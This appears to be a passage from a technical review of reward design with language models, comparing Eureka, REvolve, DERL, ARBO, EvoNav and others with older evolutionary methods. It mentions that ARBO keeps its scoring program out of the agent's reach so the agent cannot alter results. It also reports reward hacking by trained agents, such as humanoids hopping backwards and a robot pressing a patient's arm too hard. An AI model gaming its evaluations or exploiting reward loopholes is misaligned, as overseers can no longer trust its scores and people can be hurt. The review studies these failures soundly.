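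Text2Reward, published by Tianbao Xie and colleagues in 2024, also generates free-form Python code. It gives the model a hand-written outline of the environment instead of the source code. In one version, a person watches videos of the trained robot and describes what should change.

### What a language model adds

The robot hand example shows two gains. The model selected relevant variables by their names, and it could add a term that the earlier formula lacked. Eureka's model can also choose from everything in the environment's code, whereas genetic programming needed a short list of inputs.

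Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. When they gave Eureka an expert's reward as its starting point, the result was better than both the expert's reward and Eureka's own unaided one on all of the several two-handed tasks they tried, even where the expert's reward was poor. Their explanation fits the mistakes that participants made in Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty exercise.

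The third gain is that a person can ask for a change in ordinary language instead of working out which term is missing from a template. With Eureka, a person watched a humanoid run and typed comments, which GPT-4 used to revise the reward. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting gait with videos of the agent trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the new gait, although it was slower, because the fitness function had measured only part of what people wanted from a running humanoid.

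The model still depends on what the environment exposes, so it cannot penalise a spill that no variable records.

### How later papers describe the earlier methods

Ma and colleagues write that earlier evolutionary attempts "search over only parameters within provided reward templates", and cite three papers. The description fits the two AutoRL studies but not the 2010 paper by Niekum and colleagues, whose search changed the structure of reward programs as well as their numbers.

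The practical difference was smaller than this suggests, because those programs seem to have been simple formulas with few inputs. Still, researchers were searching over reward programs 13 years before Eureka. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) correctly describes this search as "mutating expressions directly".

Other descriptions need correcting too:

- Ma and colleagues say that inverse reinforcement learning produces black-box rewards that people cannot interpret. One of the papers they cite is Abbeel and Ng's, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features.
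- Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, call gradient methods unsuitable for reward design because there is no differentiable measure of success. PGRD needed only the numerical values of the designer's measure and estimated the gradient from them.
- Chang and colleagues say that Text2Reward relied heavily on task-specific templates. Hazra and colleagues describe its output as versatile Python code, which agrees with the account in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

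These mistakes make the change in 2023 look larger than it was. The language model's main contribution was to propose much better candidate reward functions from the start.

### Is a language model better than genetic programming?

A direct test would give both methods the same tasks, variables and number of training runs. No such test seems to have been published. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* implements 14 methods, including a simplified version of the 2009 exhaustive search, but not genetic programming. All six methods in its main comparison use language models, as do the five that Li and colleagues compared with their own.

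The closest evidence comes from Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, who call their method DERL. They returned to a search space much like that of genetic programming, with a few measurements as the primitives and arithmetic to join them. For an agent in a text-based household world, g₁ records whether the task succeeded, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ score its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible reward is:

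R = g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3

An attempt that succeeds with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three parts earns 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

In each round, a small language model writes several of these formulas, and DERL trains an agent on each. DERL then updates the language model's weights so that formulas with above-average scores become more likely. In Eureka, GPT-4's weights don't change, so anything it gains from earlier rounds has to fit in the prompt.

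Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of proposing rewards for training a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three used the same search space and budget, with eight formulas per round:

| Source of the reward | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| No search, reward for correct answers only | 75.8% |
| Random samples from DERL's untrained model | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, shown the previous round's formulas and scores | 77.2% |
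| DERL's trained model | 79.2% |

GPT-4o beat random sampling by only 0.7 percentage points, although it is far larger than DERL's half-billion-parameter model. Common knowledge may not help much when there are only four primitives and their meanings are simple. The random samples also came from a language model, so the comparison did not test GPT-4o against blind mutation. The average quality of DERL's proposals rose from 75.1% to 78.3% over the rounds, while the average for GPT-4o's hardly changed.

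DERL also compensated for a misleading primitive. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the primitive for correct formatting, the model learned to give it a negative weight. A search that learns from scores can detect such a reversal without information about what the primitive measures, an advantage the older methods shared.

Any future comparison would need tasks unfamiliar to the language models, because a model might remember a published reward for a standard task, which genetic programming cannot do. Ma and colleagues chose benchmarks that appeared around or after the end of GPT-4's training data, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* acknowledges that information about its public benchmarks may have leaked into the models.

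### Populations and memory

Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the round before and discards the others. Hazra and colleagues argue that this search is greedy rather than evolutionary, and that it wastes useful parts of weaker rewards. Their system, REvolve, uses more of the traditional genetic algorithm than Eureka does. It keeps several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally moves rewards between them. GPT-4 mutates a reward by changing one of its terms, and crosses two rewards by combining their best terms. A new reward joins its island if its fitness is at least the island's average.

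In the paper's example of crossover for a self-driving car, the child reward function takes a collision penalty of −100 from one parent and its speed and distance terms from the other. Like both parents, the child limits the total reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent receives −1 for a collision rather than −100. The large penalty still ensures that no other term can outweigh the collision.

R2E, a system by Chang and colleagues, keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer writes rewards that differ from those five, the Guardian makes small repairs such as rescaling a term that is too large, and the Evolver combines two good rewards. Each round has 16 candidates, and as the search goes on, the program assigns fewer of them to the Explorer and more to the other two. Keeping the best candidates and shifting from exploration to refinement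 are both old ideas in evolutionary search, but the language model can partly take the code's meaning into account when applying them.

Li and colleagues went further and kept every candidate. In seven searches with a fixed selection rule, they found that 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in any later prompt. Each had required a full training run, yet the language model was never given information about what had gone wrong. AutoRL's statistical model, by contrast, had learned from failures as well as successes.

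In ARBO, a language model works as an agent with access to files. Before writing each new batch of candidate rewards, it can look up the code, score, training curves and error messages of every past candidate, and it keeps notes on what it thinks went wrong. The program that trains and scores the candidates is outside the agent's reach, so the agent cannot alter the results. The agent also starts afresh on a fixed schedule, because it may otherwise spend too long refining one reward.

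With 128 candidates per search, ARBO's rewards led to an average success rate of 92% on ten two-handed tasks, compared with 79% for Eureka. Halfway through the budget, ARBO had already passed the other methods' final results. Its advantage was largest in running a simulated power grid, where useful feedback is rare, while all the methods did about equally well at controlling traffic lights. ARBO also required a capable language model, and it achieved almost nothing with one that does not reason before it answers.

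It is not clear which way of organising the search is best. REvolve was the strongest of the six published methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, and it beat Eureka in Chang and colleagues' Isaac tests. But in Li and colleagues' tests it scored 66% to Eureka's 79%. The three studies used different language models, tasks and budgets.

### Cheaper ways to reject a bad reward

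Language models have reduced the number of candidate reward functions to test more than they have reduced the time each test takes. Eureka relied on a simulator that can speed up training by up to 1,000 times, but many tasks have no such simulator. Li and colleagues estimate that a single evaluation in robotics or power-grid control takes several hours.

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, therefore spread the scoring over three stages for a robot that has to move through a crowd. The first stage trains no agents. It takes recorded trips and ranks them by a simple rule, in which success matters most, then progress, then collisions. It then checks whether a candidate reward would put the trips in the same order. Suppose the rule ranks four trips A, B, C, D and the candidate ranks them A, C, B, D. Two trips are each one place out, so the rank correlation is:

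1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

The program averages such correlations over many moments and situations, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The second stage trains small agents that need little compute on the remaining rewards, and the third trains full agents. After each stage, the language model revises the rewards based on the results.

Short training runs served a similar purpose in the earlier searches, and Zhou and Li also applied candidate rewards to behaviour they had already recorded. A sparse reward can pass the ranking check by ranking finished trips well and still be useless for learning. The check will also miss any loophole that no recorded trip exploits.

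In a simulated crowd with randomly varied people, EvoNav's robot reached its goal on 93.2% of trips, compared with 89.4% for CrowdNav++, an established method with a hand-written reward, and 86.7% for Eureka. However, EvoNav's robot intruded on people's personal space more than CrowdNav++'s did, scoring 7.71 against 4.18 on a measure where lower is better. Eureka's robot also intruded more than CrowdNav++'s, with a score of 7.26. The ranking rule in EvoNav's first stage does not include personal space.

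### Who judges the agents?

Language models have changed the fitness function less than any other part of the old outer loop. Hazra and colleagues call the need for one a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", because someone who could write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward just as easily. AutoRL's results suggest that this argument is too strong for walking, but it is more convincing for driving.

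REvolve therefore uses people as the fitness function. They watch pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better driver. The program turns their choices into scores with the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The judges also tick boxes for what was good or bad, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the reward. People can judge the behaviour they see without writing a formula for it, but somebody has to watch new clips in every generation. The comparisons in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* and by Li and colleagues used an automatic version of REvolve, so they tested its use of populations but not its human judging.

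A language model could replace these judges too, but its errors can send the search in the wrong direction. Baek, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PCGRLLM*, used GPT-4o to write rewards for agents that build game levels from a short story, such as one in which the player must meet a bat before reaching a key. A path-finding program normally checked whether each level fitted the story. In one experiment, GPT-4o scored the levels instead. These are the results for two ways of organising the search:

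| Search | Scored by | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Path-finding program | 0.001 | 0.163 |
| Tree | GPT-4o | 0.261 | 0.050 |
| Graph | Path-finding program | 0.053 | 0.142 |
| Graph | GPT-4o | 0.125 | 0.069 |

Feedback improved the results when the program did the scoring and made them worse when GPT-4o did. The starting values differ widely even though neither search had yet used feedback, so the size of each change is unreliable, but the direction was the same in both searches.

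A newer model did better as a judge. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces ERA-U, a method in which Claude Opus 5 scores agents from images of their behaviour and numbers describing their state. The model never sees the benchmark's score, yet ERA-U outranked every published method except REvolve. According to the paper, such a judge can still miss what the images don't show. In one case the camera angle hid the outcome, and a person had to notice this.

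Official scores can also mislead a search. Two of the researchers watched 67 trained humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl. The nine that had earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward all moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the humanoids hop backwards or rock on the spot, and these scored about as well, so the fault lay in the benchmark. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

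### Guarantees that generated code lacks

Some of the earlier methods came with proofs that do not cover reward code written by a language model. For example, potential-based shaping provably cannot change which policy is best. Eureka's reward for the robot hand gives up to 0.3 on every step for keeping a fingertip near the object, whether or not the object turns, and no theorem rules out an agent learning to collect this reward without turning the object. A designer could restore the guarantee by asking the model only for a potential and using a fixed program to calculate the shaping reward from it, but would still need a task reward to add the shaping reward to.

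PGRD's weights approach a stable equilibrium under known conditions. No similar result is known for repeated rewriting by a language model, and a new round can produce worse rewards than the last. Exhaustive search tests every reward in its space, so it finds the best one unless noise in the scores changes the ranking, while Eureka returns only the best of the candidates that GPT-4 wrote.

A reward machine's memory is explicit, and QRM's convergence proof relies on this. The reward function printed in the Eureka paper receives only the current values of its variables, so, like any memoryless reward, it can't depend on past events unless the environment's code already records them.
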